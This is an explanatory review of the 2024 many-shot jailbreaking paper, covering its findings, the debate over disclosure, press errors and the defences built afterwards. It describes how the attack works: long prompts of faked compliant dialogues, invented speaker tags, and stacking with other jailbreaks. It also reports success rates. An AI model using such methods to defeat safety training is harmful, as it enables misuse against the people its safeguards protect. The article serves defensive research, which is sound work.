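# The reception of the 2024 many-shot jailbreaking paper and the research that followed it

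## What the paper claimed in April 2024

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way to get a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. A jailbreak is any input that defeats safety training. In this one, the attacker fills a very long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Each example question with its answer is called a "shot", and the attack can use hundreds of them.

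*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) named the attack and measured how its strength grows with prompt length. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released the paper on 2 April 2024 after briefing other developers. Cem Anil, who worked at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, conceived and led the project. Most of the 33 co-authors were at Anthropic, and a few came from Stanford, Harvard and the research organisation Constellation.

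Longer context windows improved AI products but also made the attack practical. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A little over a year later, some models accepted a million or more, enough for several long novels.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a public summary published with the paper, explains the attack in general terms. The prompt contains an invented conversation in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions. The model still refuses the final request after a handful of such exchanges, but tends to answer after a very large number (the tests went up to 256). It picks up the pattern from the prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers fixed by training. This ability, called in-context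 learning, also lets a user teach a model a new format by showing it a few samples. The basic attack needed access to a model through its programming interface, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert invented conversation histories.

### Earlier work on short prompts

Jailbreaking by example was already known. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, listed a milder version as "few-shot hacking" in their taxonomy of jailbreaks. The attacker supplies a few wrongly labelled examples, such as kind sentences marked as negative, and the model then mislabels the next sentence in the same way. This counted as a jailbreak even if it didn't involve safety training, because Rao and colleagues included any deliberate departure from the developer's intentions.

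In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) described the In-Context Attack, which is many-shot jailbreaking with fewer examples, or "shots". In the May 2024 revision of their paper, they report tests with up to 20 shots on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. GPT-4 answered 1% of the requests after five shots, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. The smaller open models could fit only ten or fifteen shots in their 4,096-token context windows. The GPT-4 result casts some doubt on Anil and colleagues' judgement that standard safety training is enough to handle the short form of the attack and fails only with long contexts.

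*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) had also predicted on theoretical grounds that prompt length would matter. It treats a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, with safety training keeping the weight of the ill-behaved component small. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of bad behaviour raises that weight, because it is evidence for the ill-behaved component. If every further sentence separates the two components by at least some fixed amount on average, a long enough prompt can bring the model's behaviour arbitrarily close to that of the ill-behaved component. Training that reduces an undesired behaviour without removing it therefore always leaves some prompt that elicits it.

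The proof applies to models that satisfy its assumptions, and real models may not. Wei and colleagues used a similar mixture to derive how many shots an attacker needs. They found that the number grows only with the logarithm of how rare the harmful component is, so making that component a thousand times rarer adds a fixed number of shots.

### Claim 1: the attack works on models from several developers

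Anil and colleagues tested five models: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. The test items were yes/no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, and the shots showed an assistant giving the malign answer. Around 128 shots were enough to make all five models adopt the behaviour. Three co-authors from outside Anthropic, Rylan Schaeffer, Naomi Bashkansky and Samuel Svenningsen, ran the experiments on the other companies' models. The team left out Google's models because they did not expose the probabilities needed for the measurements.

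The team also tested whether Claude 2.0 would answer openly harmful requests, such as how to commit a crime, which is more serious than answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy. They measured the attack success rate, the share of these requests that the model answered instead of refusing. An automatic classifier judged the replies; it had agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases. The results for four categories of request were as follows.

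| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts was nearly 70,000 tokens, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in the attack's effectiveness up to that length, though it was rising more slowly by then in the discrimination category. Another test used harmless questions and shots in which the assistant insulted the user. About eight shots were enough to make Claude 2.0 answer with insults more than half the time.

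Anthropic's publicity extended the claim somewhat beyond five models. The company's announcement thread, which Schaeffer reproduces in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, describes the technique as effective on "most large language models".

The paper also has a section headed "Independent Replication", which tests the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best rival attack already measured on the benchmark had a 2% success rate against the same model. Rajashree Agrawal of Constellation led this work, using a separate codebase and different design choices. The separate codebase guards against a bug in the main code, but the result is not outside confirmation, because the people who did the work were members of the same team and co-authors of the paper, and Anil and colleagues call it an "unofficial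 attempt" at replication.

### Claim 2: its strength follows a power law

When a model refuses nearly every time, an attack's success rate can be 0% at both four and eight shots even if the attack is getting stronger. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a given answer, with the sign reversed. The score is 0 for an answer the model is certain to give and higher for less probable answers, so a falling score means the attack is getting stronger.

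The averages fitted this formula:

$$\text{negative log-likelihood} = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of shots. $C$ sets how high the curve starts, and so how improbable the harmful answer is before the examples have had much effect. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the score falls as shots are added. $K$ is a floor that the score approaches but never goes below. If $K$ is zero, the relation is a pure power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. $C$ then determines the line's intercept and $\alpha$ its steepness.

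To illustrate the effects of $C$ and $\alpha$ with invented numbers, let $K$ be 0 and suppose the jailbreak succeeds once the score falls to 1, a probability of about 37%. With $C = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the attacker needs 16 shots, because 4 divided by the square root of 16 is 1. Doubling $C$ to 8 raises the requirement to 64 shots. Keeping $C$ at 4 and halving $\alpha$ to 0.25 raises it to 256. If $\alpha$ is 0, the score stays at 4 and the jailbreak never succeeds, however many shots the attacker uses.

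So a defence that only raises $C$ makes the attacker write a longer prompt, and context windows that had grown several hundredfold in about a year left room for one. That is why Anil and colleagues cared so much about the exponent. They wanted defences that pushed it close to zero or, failing that, raised the floor $K$.

The score for an answer is the sum of its tokens' scores, so a yes/no answer can get close to 0 while a reply of several paragraphs stays in the hundreds. For long replies, the curve tracks the probability of one particular harmful text, which only indirectly measures whether the model would comply. The exact shape of the curve was also unsettled. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues fit a modified formula that levels off at small $n$ as well as at large $n$. It described some of the data better, though they acknowledged that this may be due to its extra parameter. They reported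 no error bars because they considered a trend repeated over many datasets more valuable than precision on one.

### Claim 3: the cause is ordinary in-context learning, and varied examples matter

If the attack is just in-context learning applied to bad behaviour, harmless tasks should show the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues tested this on six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense, using the base model for Claude 2.0. Performance on all six improved with the number of shots, following a power law.

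"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also includes a mathematical argument based on a simplified model. In the model, a single attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier text) averages one signal from each shot. An average over random examples varies less as the number of examples grows, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to $1/n$, a power law in the number of shots $n$.

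The paper presents it as a hypothesis that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. The similar curves suggest this but don't prove it, since two processes can produce curves of the same shape through different mechanisms. The paper's simplified model shows how a power law could arise, but not whether it arose that way in Claude, because the model's basic form yields an exponent of 1, whereas the exponents fitted to real models varied with model size. Researchers later disputed the explanation based on further experiments. The question matters for defenders because, if the mechanism is shared, disabling the attack could also damage a model's ability to learn from legitimate examples.

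The variety of the examples mattered a good deal. When the team asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. For most other target categories, mismatched examples weakened the attack, but it still succeeded more often as the team added examples. Anil and colleagues inferred that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak, but they did not test this directly.

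"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also varied the tags in the prompt that mark whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Changing them shifted the intercept substantially but left the exponent about the same.

### Claim 4: larger models are often more susceptible

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their exponents were larger, which means they learned faster from the prompt. Anthropic called this particularly concerning because the largest models are also potentially the most harmful.

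Anil and colleagues found that larger models often learned faster in context, but not on every task. Their comparison on jailbreaks used one family of models, and the published graph labels the sizes only from "tiny" to "huge". In the appendix, they reported that a formula with the same exponent for every size fitted an older family of models well on two harmless benchmarks, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics. On those benchmarks, size changed the floor of the curve but not the speed of learning. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. The paper gives no rule for telling on which tasks larger models will learn faster.

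### Claim 5: fine-tuning raises the intercept but leaves the exponent

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, either on example answers (supervised) or by reward (reinforcement learning). Developers use both to make models refuse harmful requests, which raised the question of whether more fine-tuning would stop the attack. Anil and colleagues tracked how the fitted curve changed during Anthropic's ordinary safety training. The intercept rose, so a harmful answer became less probable when the prompt contained few or no examples, but the exponent did not fall.

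The researchers then trained against the attack itself. The supervised training set contained attack prompts of up to 10 shots, each followed by a harmless answer, and harmless prompts to keep the model's behavior on those normal. They tested the trained model on prompts of up to 30 shots. For the reinforcement learning version, they replaced the usual harmlessness material with attacks of up to 10 shots and started from an early snapshot of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model. Both methods again raised the intercept and left the exponent largely unaffected.

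In the supervised experiment, harmful examples in the prompt still made harmful answers more probable after enough training, but harmless examples no longer had the corresponding effect. This was presumably because the model already gave harmless answers by default.

Anthropic said that fine-tuning had "merely delayed" the jailbreak. Anil and colleagues conceded that a long enough delay might be all the protection a model with a fixed context window needs. But they doubted that this protection would last, because combining the attack with another known jailbreak reduced the number of shots required.

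The conclusion goes further than the evidence, however. The training examples had at most 10 shots and the tests at most 30, while the claim covers prompts of any length, including the hundreds of shots at which the attack is strongest. Anil and colleagues did not try training on long attacks, and they allowed that "qualitative changes" to fine-tuning might do better. Other researchers later disputed the claim.

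### Claim 6: changing the prompt before the model reads it can work

Shortening the context window would be the surest defence, but users would lose what they value in a long one. The team instead used Claude 2.0 to compare two methods of altering incoming prompts. The first, the In-Context Defense of Wei and colleagues, places examples of refusals before the user's text. The second, which Francesco Mosconi of Anthropic developed, puts a warning before and after the user's text, telling the model that it may be facing a trick and is free to refuse.

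Against attacks of 205 shots in the deception category, the refusal examples cut the success rate only from 61% to 54%. The warning cut it to 2%. Results with shorter attacks were similar. (The appendix describes the test questions as coming from all the harm categories, which may be why the undefended rate is 61% here and 73% in the main results for deception.)

The weak effect of the refusal examples is unsurprising, since the team used 20 of them against ten times as many harmful examples. Wei and colleagues had met the same difficulty on a small scale with Vicuna, an open model, where two refusals reduced the success rate of a ten-shot attack from 87% to 56%. A defender could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues considered it impractical to keep adjusting a defence to the size of the attack.

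With the warning, attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. This was the most hopeful result in the paper, and Anthropic included it in the public summary. The team did not test how the warning affects a model's usefulness. A model told that its user may be trying to trick it could also start refusing long, innocent prompts, which the attack success rate does not measure.

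## The advance briefing, the press and the NeurIPS publication in 2024

### The advance briefing

In Anthropic's post of 2 April 2024 on many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues wrote that they had briefed other AI developers before publishing and had confidentially shared the details with many researchers in academia and at competing companies. In the version of the paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference held that December, they added that they had held a "responsible disclosure meeting" with many providers of language models after discovering how well the attack worked. They presented their findings there, including those on defences, which gave the providers some guidance on what to try.

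In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately, and usually waiting for a fix before publishing. Anthropic describes a trial of a similar process with other AI labs in an undated policy page, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, and concedes that nobody yet knows what the best practices are. Software makers can usually patch a flaw, but no one had a complete fix for many-shot jailbreaking when Anthropic published its paper.

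Anthropic has not said which companies it briefed, when it briefed them or what they changed as a result. According to the paper's reference list, the team consulted OpenAI's model documentation on 28 January 2024, so work involving those models was probably under way at least two months before publication. The briefing, however, could have taken place at any point after the team discovered the attack. No company that was briefed seems to have published its own account. Meta later trained its Llama 3.1 models against the attack, but the paper was public by then, so this doesn't show that Meta was briefed.

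The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, provided partial corroboration. Its March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, said it had helped notify researchers at other member firms about "several jailbreaking vulnerabilities" that Anthropic had published. Many-shot jailbreaking may well have been one of them, but the announcement doesn't identify any.

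Anthropic wrote in its post that it had "implemented mitigations" on its systems, but it did not identify them. The team had tested its most successful defence on Claude 2.0, but by April the company's current models were the Claude 3 family. It was still studying how such defences would affect the newer models' usefulness. Outsiders therefore could not tell how well protected the current Claude models were when the attack became public.

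### The case for publishing

Publishing a jailbreak can help attackers, and the risk was greater here because the idea is so simple that a general description gives most of it away. Anthropic could not have warned the whole research community while keeping the method from everyone else. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic wrote the paper's statement on broader impacts, in which Anil and colleagues conceded that malicious actors could "easily adopt" the attack but judged that the benefits of disclosure "currently outweigh" the risk. The post gave four reasons for publishing.

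The most persuasive argument for publishing is that someone else would probably have found the attack soon, if they hadn't already. Wei and colleagues had published a version with up to 20 shots, and context windows were growing quickly. In the NeurIPS version, Anil and colleagues also cite two other groups who were concurrently scaling up ordinary in-context learning to many examples. Anyone who combined these two lines of work would have arrived at many-shot jailbreaking. If rediscovery was close, silence would have delayed attackers only briefly, and developers outside the briefing would have been unaware of the problem in the meantime.

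Anthropic also argued that the models of 2024 were not yet capable enough to pose "truly catastrophic risks", but that future models might be. It said it was better to find and fix the weakness while mistakes had less serious consequences. Ganguli added in the statement that few organisations had yet deployed language models in areas such as defence, healthcare and infrastructure.

The team generated its harmful examples with an unreleased model that had no harmlessness training. The post does not mention this, but it partly supports this argument. An attacker who already has such a model gains from jailbreaking a second one only if the second can provide information or perform tasks that the first cannot. This limits the harm from publication, but less than it might seem to, because the team had found that examples on other topics could be enough to jailbreak a model. An attacker might therefore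 extract information that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

The argument from limited capabilities holds only as long as models' capabilities stay limited. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) describes how Anthropic has since handled hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can tell other affected companies about it, but they must coordinate the timing with Anthropic before disclosing it publicly.

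Anthropic's third reason was that wider awareness would speed up work on a fix. The briefing had already reached many large developers, so the gain from publication had to come mainly from people who had not been briefed, such as academics and smaller companies. Anil and colleagues acknowledged that fully preventing the attack might be impossible, and suggested that in that case their findings could inform public policy.

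Finally, Anthropic wanted to encourage a culture in which developers and researchers share exploits openly. This is the weakest reason for telling the public, because companies can share exploits with one another in private, which is largely what happened later. The Frontier Model Forum restricted its information-sharing to member firms, and its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things. Outside researchers had fewer options because, according to AI Frontiers, most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

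On balance, Anthropic's decision to publish in April 2024 looks sound, mostly because others were likely to discover the attack themselves and the models of the time had limited abilities. Publishing a similarly simple attack on a much more capable system would be harder to justify.

### Press coverage

Journalists relied heavily on Anthropic's post, which left out some of the paper's qualifications. It does not mention that the basic attack required programming access, and its text does not name any of the four competing models that the team tested.

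The Decoder's *Anthropic study reveals how malicious examples can bypass LLM safety measures* gave the most accurate account of the attack, correctly describing an invented dialogue and a final question within a single prompt. It made a small mistake in suggesting that the attack works more efficiently on models with larger context windows. A larger window makes room for more shots but doesn't make each one more effective.

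SiliconANGLE made a more serious error on the day of publication in *Anthropic researchers detail how ‘many-shot jailbreaking’ can manipulate AI responses* (2024), which lists fine-tuning among the defences that "showed promise in significantly reducing the attack success rate". But Anil and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning only delayed the attack. Readers could easily conclude that developers already knew how to prevent the attack through training.

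Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*, a later article, has the most errors:

- The headline names Claude 3 Opus, but the team ran its main experiments on Claude 2.0, as the article itself mentions further down.
- The article reports that the attack worked on Google's Gemini. The team had not tested any Google model.
- It describes the attacker as entering the invented conversation first and asking the harmful question in a second prompt. In the paper, both are part of one prompt.
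- It puts the success rate below 10% for prompts of four to 32 shots. At 32 shots, the rate was already higher than that in two of the four categories.

The mistake about the second prompt matters because it makes the attack sound like something anyone could do in an ordinary chat window.

The confusion about Gemini may have started with the paper's abstract, which names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose larger context windows made the attack feasible. A hasty reader could take this for a list of companies whose models had failed the test. Gemini may have been just as vulnerable, but the paper provides no evidence either way. The same error appears in *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, an AI-generated entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of AI incidents. The entry classifies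 the finding as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because there were no reports of actual harm.

The most successful defence was a warning placed around the user's text. Anthropic's own post caused a misunderstanding by introducing it as one of several methods involving "classification and modification of the prompt". The Decoder and Live Science both repeated this description, and their readers could reasonably have imagined a filter that detects attacks. Live Science also attributed the result to "existing safety training techniques", although this defence involved no training.

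Both outlets repeated Anthropic's statement that it had warned other developers. Neither quoted a developer who had received the warning.

### Early reactions

A SiliconANGLE writer questioned whether the research was worth doing. The writer asked "so what?" if someone tricks a model into explaining how to pick a lock, since the information is available elsewhere. The writer also found it disturbing that a well-funded company seemed more concerned with "censoring results" than with their quality.

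Lock-picking was only the illustration in Anthropic's post, and the team's test requests also covered weapons and disinformation. But the objection does identify a real limit in the evidence, because the team's classifier checked whether the model had refused. A high attack success rate therefore shows that safety training failed, but not that the answers were accurate or gave a criminal anything that a web search would not. Much of this criticism is compatible with Anthropic's view that current models posed no catastrophic risk. The company was worried about what the weakness would mean in later models.

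Some developers thought the finding was already known. In *Jailbreaking research out of Anthropic*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user called it "kind of obvious" and recalled breaking a custom chatbot by filling its context with as much believable example conversation as possible. The user gave no measurements and could no longer find the original post. Another compared the attack to a trick from before OpenAI introduced ChatML, a format that marks who is speaking, and wrote that it was easy then to make any model say horrible things by "priming" it with a suitable dialogue.

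The complaint is fair as a comment on the basic idea. Jailbreaking by example was not new. Wei and colleagues had even found that the examples could work when they did not match the final request, and Anil and colleagues presented their own work as extending that result. The 2024 paper mainly added measurements of how the attack's strength grew over hundreds of shots and how different kinds of training changed that growth. A developer could not have learned from forum anecdotes whether another round of safety training would solve the problem, but the anecdotes do support Anthropic's argument that the attack would not have stayed secret for long.

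The user who remembered the older trick also doubted that any general-purpose model could be perfectly aligned against so many kinds of attack, and proposed a separate moderation system instead of further changes to the model. The paper's results gave this proposal some support, since altering the prompt had worked much better than fine-tuning.

### Peer review and the NeurIPS version

Anil and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at NeurIPS 2024. Rylan Schaeffer, who ran tests on Llama 2 and Mistral for them, has written that he also helped Anil respond to the peer reviewers. Some of the differences between the April and NeurIPS versions may have resulted from that exchange.

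The main results did not change in the NeurIPS version, which has the same five models, the same power-law formula and the same success rates for the two prompt-based defences. Several revisions correct or clarify the description of the experiments. In April, Anil and colleagues had written that one variant of the attack translated the dialogues into another language. In the later version, they specify that they translated only the speaker tags, a much smaller change to the prompt. The model they trained against the attack with reinforcement learning is Claude Instant in the April text and a smaller version of Claude 2.0 in the later one. It isn't clear whether these are the same model.

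The revised NeurIPS paper describes the successful warning defence as "closely related" to one that Xie and colleagues had published in 2023, whereas the April version mentioned no predecessor. The introduction is also more cautious about model size. The April version said the attack "tends to be" more effective on larger models, while the NeurIPS version says it is "often" more effective on them.

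The team tested many-shot jailbreaking in combination with another attack, in which a computer searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. The string helped greatly when the prompt contained no examples, but much less when it contained many. In April, the team speculated that a better string might combine well with a long prompt. In the NeurIPS publication, they added that they had tested the combination in only one direction, which could have affected the result.

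A new appendix examines how the model internally represents unfamiliar speaker tags. Over successive examples, these representations came to resemble those of the real user and assistant tags, which may help explain why changing the tags did not stop the attack. Removing the real tags from user text may also not protect a model, because it could learn from the prompt to treat substitutes in the same way.

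In the NeurIPS introduction, Anil and colleagues call the attack a "fruit-fly" for long-context vulnerabilities, meaning a simple case that researchers can study to learn about a larger class. They describe other vulnerabilities of this kind in an appendix. A model's behaviour may drift over a long conversation, as Bing Chat's did before Microsoft limited the length of its conversations. An attacker might also hide harmful material in a document that looks legitimate, such as a textbook, and wait for a model to read it.

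The revision does not fill the largest gaps in the evidence. It adds no tests on Google's models, no training on longer attacks and no measure of the warning defence's downsides for ordinary users.

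## Defences built by other developers and researchers from 2024 to 2026

### Meta's training for Llama 3.1

In July 2024 Meta released the freely downloadable Llama 3.1 models and described their safety training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's researchers wrote that models with long context windows are vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking unless developers take specific measures against it. They added examples to the supervised fine-tuning data in which the prompt contains demonstrations of unsafe behaviour but the assistant responds safely. They report that this greatly reduced the violation rate, the share of replies that break Meta's safety policy, and effectively neutralised the attack even at 256 shots.

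Anil and colleagues had found that similar training only delayed the jailbreak. Meta's better result is hard to explain because its researchers did not say how long their training attacks were or how the violation rate changed with the number of shots. Their training may have lowered the exponent, or raised the intercept so much that 256 shots were no longer enough.

Meta's researchers also report "little to no impact" on how often the model refuses harmless requests. However, they did not measure this on the many-shot test, because it had no matching set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Across all their long-context tests, the largest Llama model was safer than two rival systems but refused more harmless requests than one of them. Outsiders can't reproduce the comparison because the tests were internal and the rivals anonymous.

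People outside Meta later jailbroke the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, with 48 shots or fewer. This is consistent with Meta's result, which concerned the 405-billion-parameter version and doesn't show that the whole family is protected. Meta's researchers had also found that small models need a higher proportion of safety data to become equally safe.

### More reasoning before the answer

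In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested a defence that did not involve training models against the attack. They varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent reasoning through a problem before answering.

The clearest results came from mathematics problems. The researchers told the model to ignore any text inside a marked part of the prompt, then filled that part with examples of the wrong answers an attacker wanted. In one version every answer was 42, and in another it was the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. However, when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, small increases in reasoning initially helped the attack, probably because the model needed some computation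 to follow the pattern.

Extra reasoning can beat an attack of a given length, but the attacker can still gain by writing a longer one, and the defender then has to use more computation. Attacks on the mathematics tasks are also easier to defend against than real jailbreaks, because the prompt states the rule and it is clear what counts as breaking it.

Results on harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on a standard set of such requests, but up to 25% of the time on a reworded version, where more reasoning did not seem to help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since even human judges often disagree about whether a reply gives general information or real help with a crime. They may be right, but they still have no evidence that longer reasoning stops many-shot attacks on the requests that safety training mainly targets.

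An attacker may also try to stop the model from reasoning. The OpenAI team combined 64 shots with a prompt designed to do this, and found o1-preview much more resistant than o1-mini. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu and Xiang found that smaller open models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also become more robust to attacks in general when they reason for longer, provided attackers can't see the reasoning. If attackers can see it, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. This is a serious limitation for downloadable models, because whoever runs one can read everything it generates.

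### Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (April 2025) was the most direct challenge to the original paper's claim about fine-tuning. Nina Panickssery, who wrote it with Ackerman, had also co-written the original paper. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including attacks of 8 to 65 shots in which an assistant insulted the user and attacks of 8 to 49 shots in which it answered harmful requests. Every attack ended with a refusal or a civil reply.

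Half of the attacks used the model's real speaker tags. The other half used invented tags, because a company hosting a model can remove the real ones from user input, a defence known as input sanitization, and attackers then have to make up their own. The researchers also included ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's normal manner and its ability to learn from examples.

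They tested the model on four sets of attacks, two of which came from sources they had not used in training. The table gives the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, in that order, judged appropriate. The attacks had 48 shots, except in the third set of harmful requests, where they had 28.

| Test set | Original model | Original model with sanitization | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model with sanitization |
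|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 4 / 3 | 27 / 46 | 100 / 97 | 99 / 98 |
| Harmful requests 1 | 56 / 54 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 97 |
| Harmful requests 2 (new source) | 71 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Harmful requests 3 (new source) | 79 / 78 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 96 | 100 / 99 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated successful attacks on all four sets. Sanitization alone worked as well on the harmful requests, but the model still insulted users in more than half of its replies.

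Ackerman and Panickssery also measured how the probability of a bad reply changed as they added examples. On a logarithmic plot, the original model's line for insults had a slope of −0.013, and fine-tuning changed this to 0.001, which is practically flat. With the original slope, the model's share of appropriate replies had fallen from 98% with no examples to 3% or 4% with 48. On the two sets from new sources, the slope became slightly positive after fine-tuning, so further examples no longer helped the attacker.

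The first set of harmful requests was the exception, with a slope that was still −0.011 after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the model would start to fail on these requests at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they thought the model's context window was 8,192 tokens. But Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, and *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports tests of Llama models with 512 shots. The projected failure point is therefore well within the model's actual context window, but Ackerman and Panickssery did not test prompts of that length.

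The fine-tuning did little damage in other respects. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and did equally well on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt, labelling binary digits as odd or even. Anil and colleagues had worried that a defence against the attack might harm this kind of learning, so the result is encouraging, although the task is simple. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within the margin of error.

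The main drawback was in long, ordinary conversations. When the judges compared the two models' replies side by side, they preferred the original model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model used fewer lists and explained less, but its replies were not significantly less appropriate when the judges rated them one at a time. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that fine-tuning on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the problem. That seems likely, since the change is one of style, but they did not try it.

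They had less success with other methods. Altering the model's internal activations to help it distinguish its own words from the user's either had too little effect or disrupted normal behaviour. Training the model to predict the bad replies inside the attacks flattened the slopes very well, but they abandoned this because of the danger that the model would learn to behave badly itself.

### Why the results differ

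Ackerman and Panickssery credit the substitute tags for the flatter slopes, writing that without them the fine-tuned model does not generalise beyond its training data. This is plausible, because a model trained on only one format can learn to resist just that format, while varied tags push it to recognise embedded conversations of any kind. But the paper gives no figures for a model trained without the substitute tags, so readers can't check how much difference they made.

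The length of the training attacks could explain the difference at least as well. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so much of their test used attacks longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery never tested beyond the lengths in their training data. Their flat slopes show that a model can learn to resist attacks of those lengths, but not that it will resist much longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery reply that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope as attacks grew to hundreds of shots, but that result came from models without this training. A trained model could behave differently when attacks are longer than those it was trained on.

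The length of the attacks used in training is probably not the whole explanation either. Anil and colleagues reported a largely unchanged exponent over their full test range, including the short attacks they had trained on. If training on attacks of the right length were all that mattered, the curve should have flattened for those short attacks.

Model size could also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model resisted attacks with invented tags partly because it couldn't make sense of them. A larger model might follow such a conversation more easily. This would help explain why sanitization worked so well for them on harmful requests, while the original team found that changing the tags moved only the intercept. On insults, the only kind of attack for which the original team published this comparison, the two results agree because sanitization left the slope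 at −0.013.

Distinguishing between these explanations would require training a larger model with and without substitute tags, then testing it on attacks several times longer than those in training. Meta's 256-shot result suggests that training can work against long attacks, but without a curve of results across shot counts, we can't tell whether the exponent changed. At least for attacks of moderate length, the newer results undermine Anil and colleagues' broader conclusion that fine-tuning can only delay the attack. They are consistent with the paper's acknowledgement that different fine-tuning might succeed.

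### Filters on inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate classifier block dangerous text. The user on OpenAI's forum had proposed roughly this in 2024. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues placed Meta's filter, Llama Guard 2, in front of three models. They had to modify the many-shot attack to get it past the filter, and even then it never worked on GPT-4o.

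They then tested how quickly a filter could adapt to attacks that got through. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each kind, and retrained the filter on the results. Success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions, which for many-shot jailbreaking meant using more shots. These are averages over all six kinds, so they don't show how much protection the filter gave against longer many-shot attacks.

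Anthropic developed filters for the narrower purpose of blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cem Anil and several of his co-authors on the many-shot paper contributed to the work. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues generated artificial examples from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden, then used them to train two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

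The second classifier is well suited to stopping many-shot jailbreaking because it checks only the model's reply, not the examples in the prompt, however many there are. An attacker therefore also has to get the model to disguise its reply, and the input classifier checks prompts for requests to do this.

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 to people who could get past an early version of its filters. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues note that many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful attacks. This is good evidence that the filters made the technique unattractive, but it doesn't measure the technique's success rate, and they don't report how many participants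 seriously tried it.

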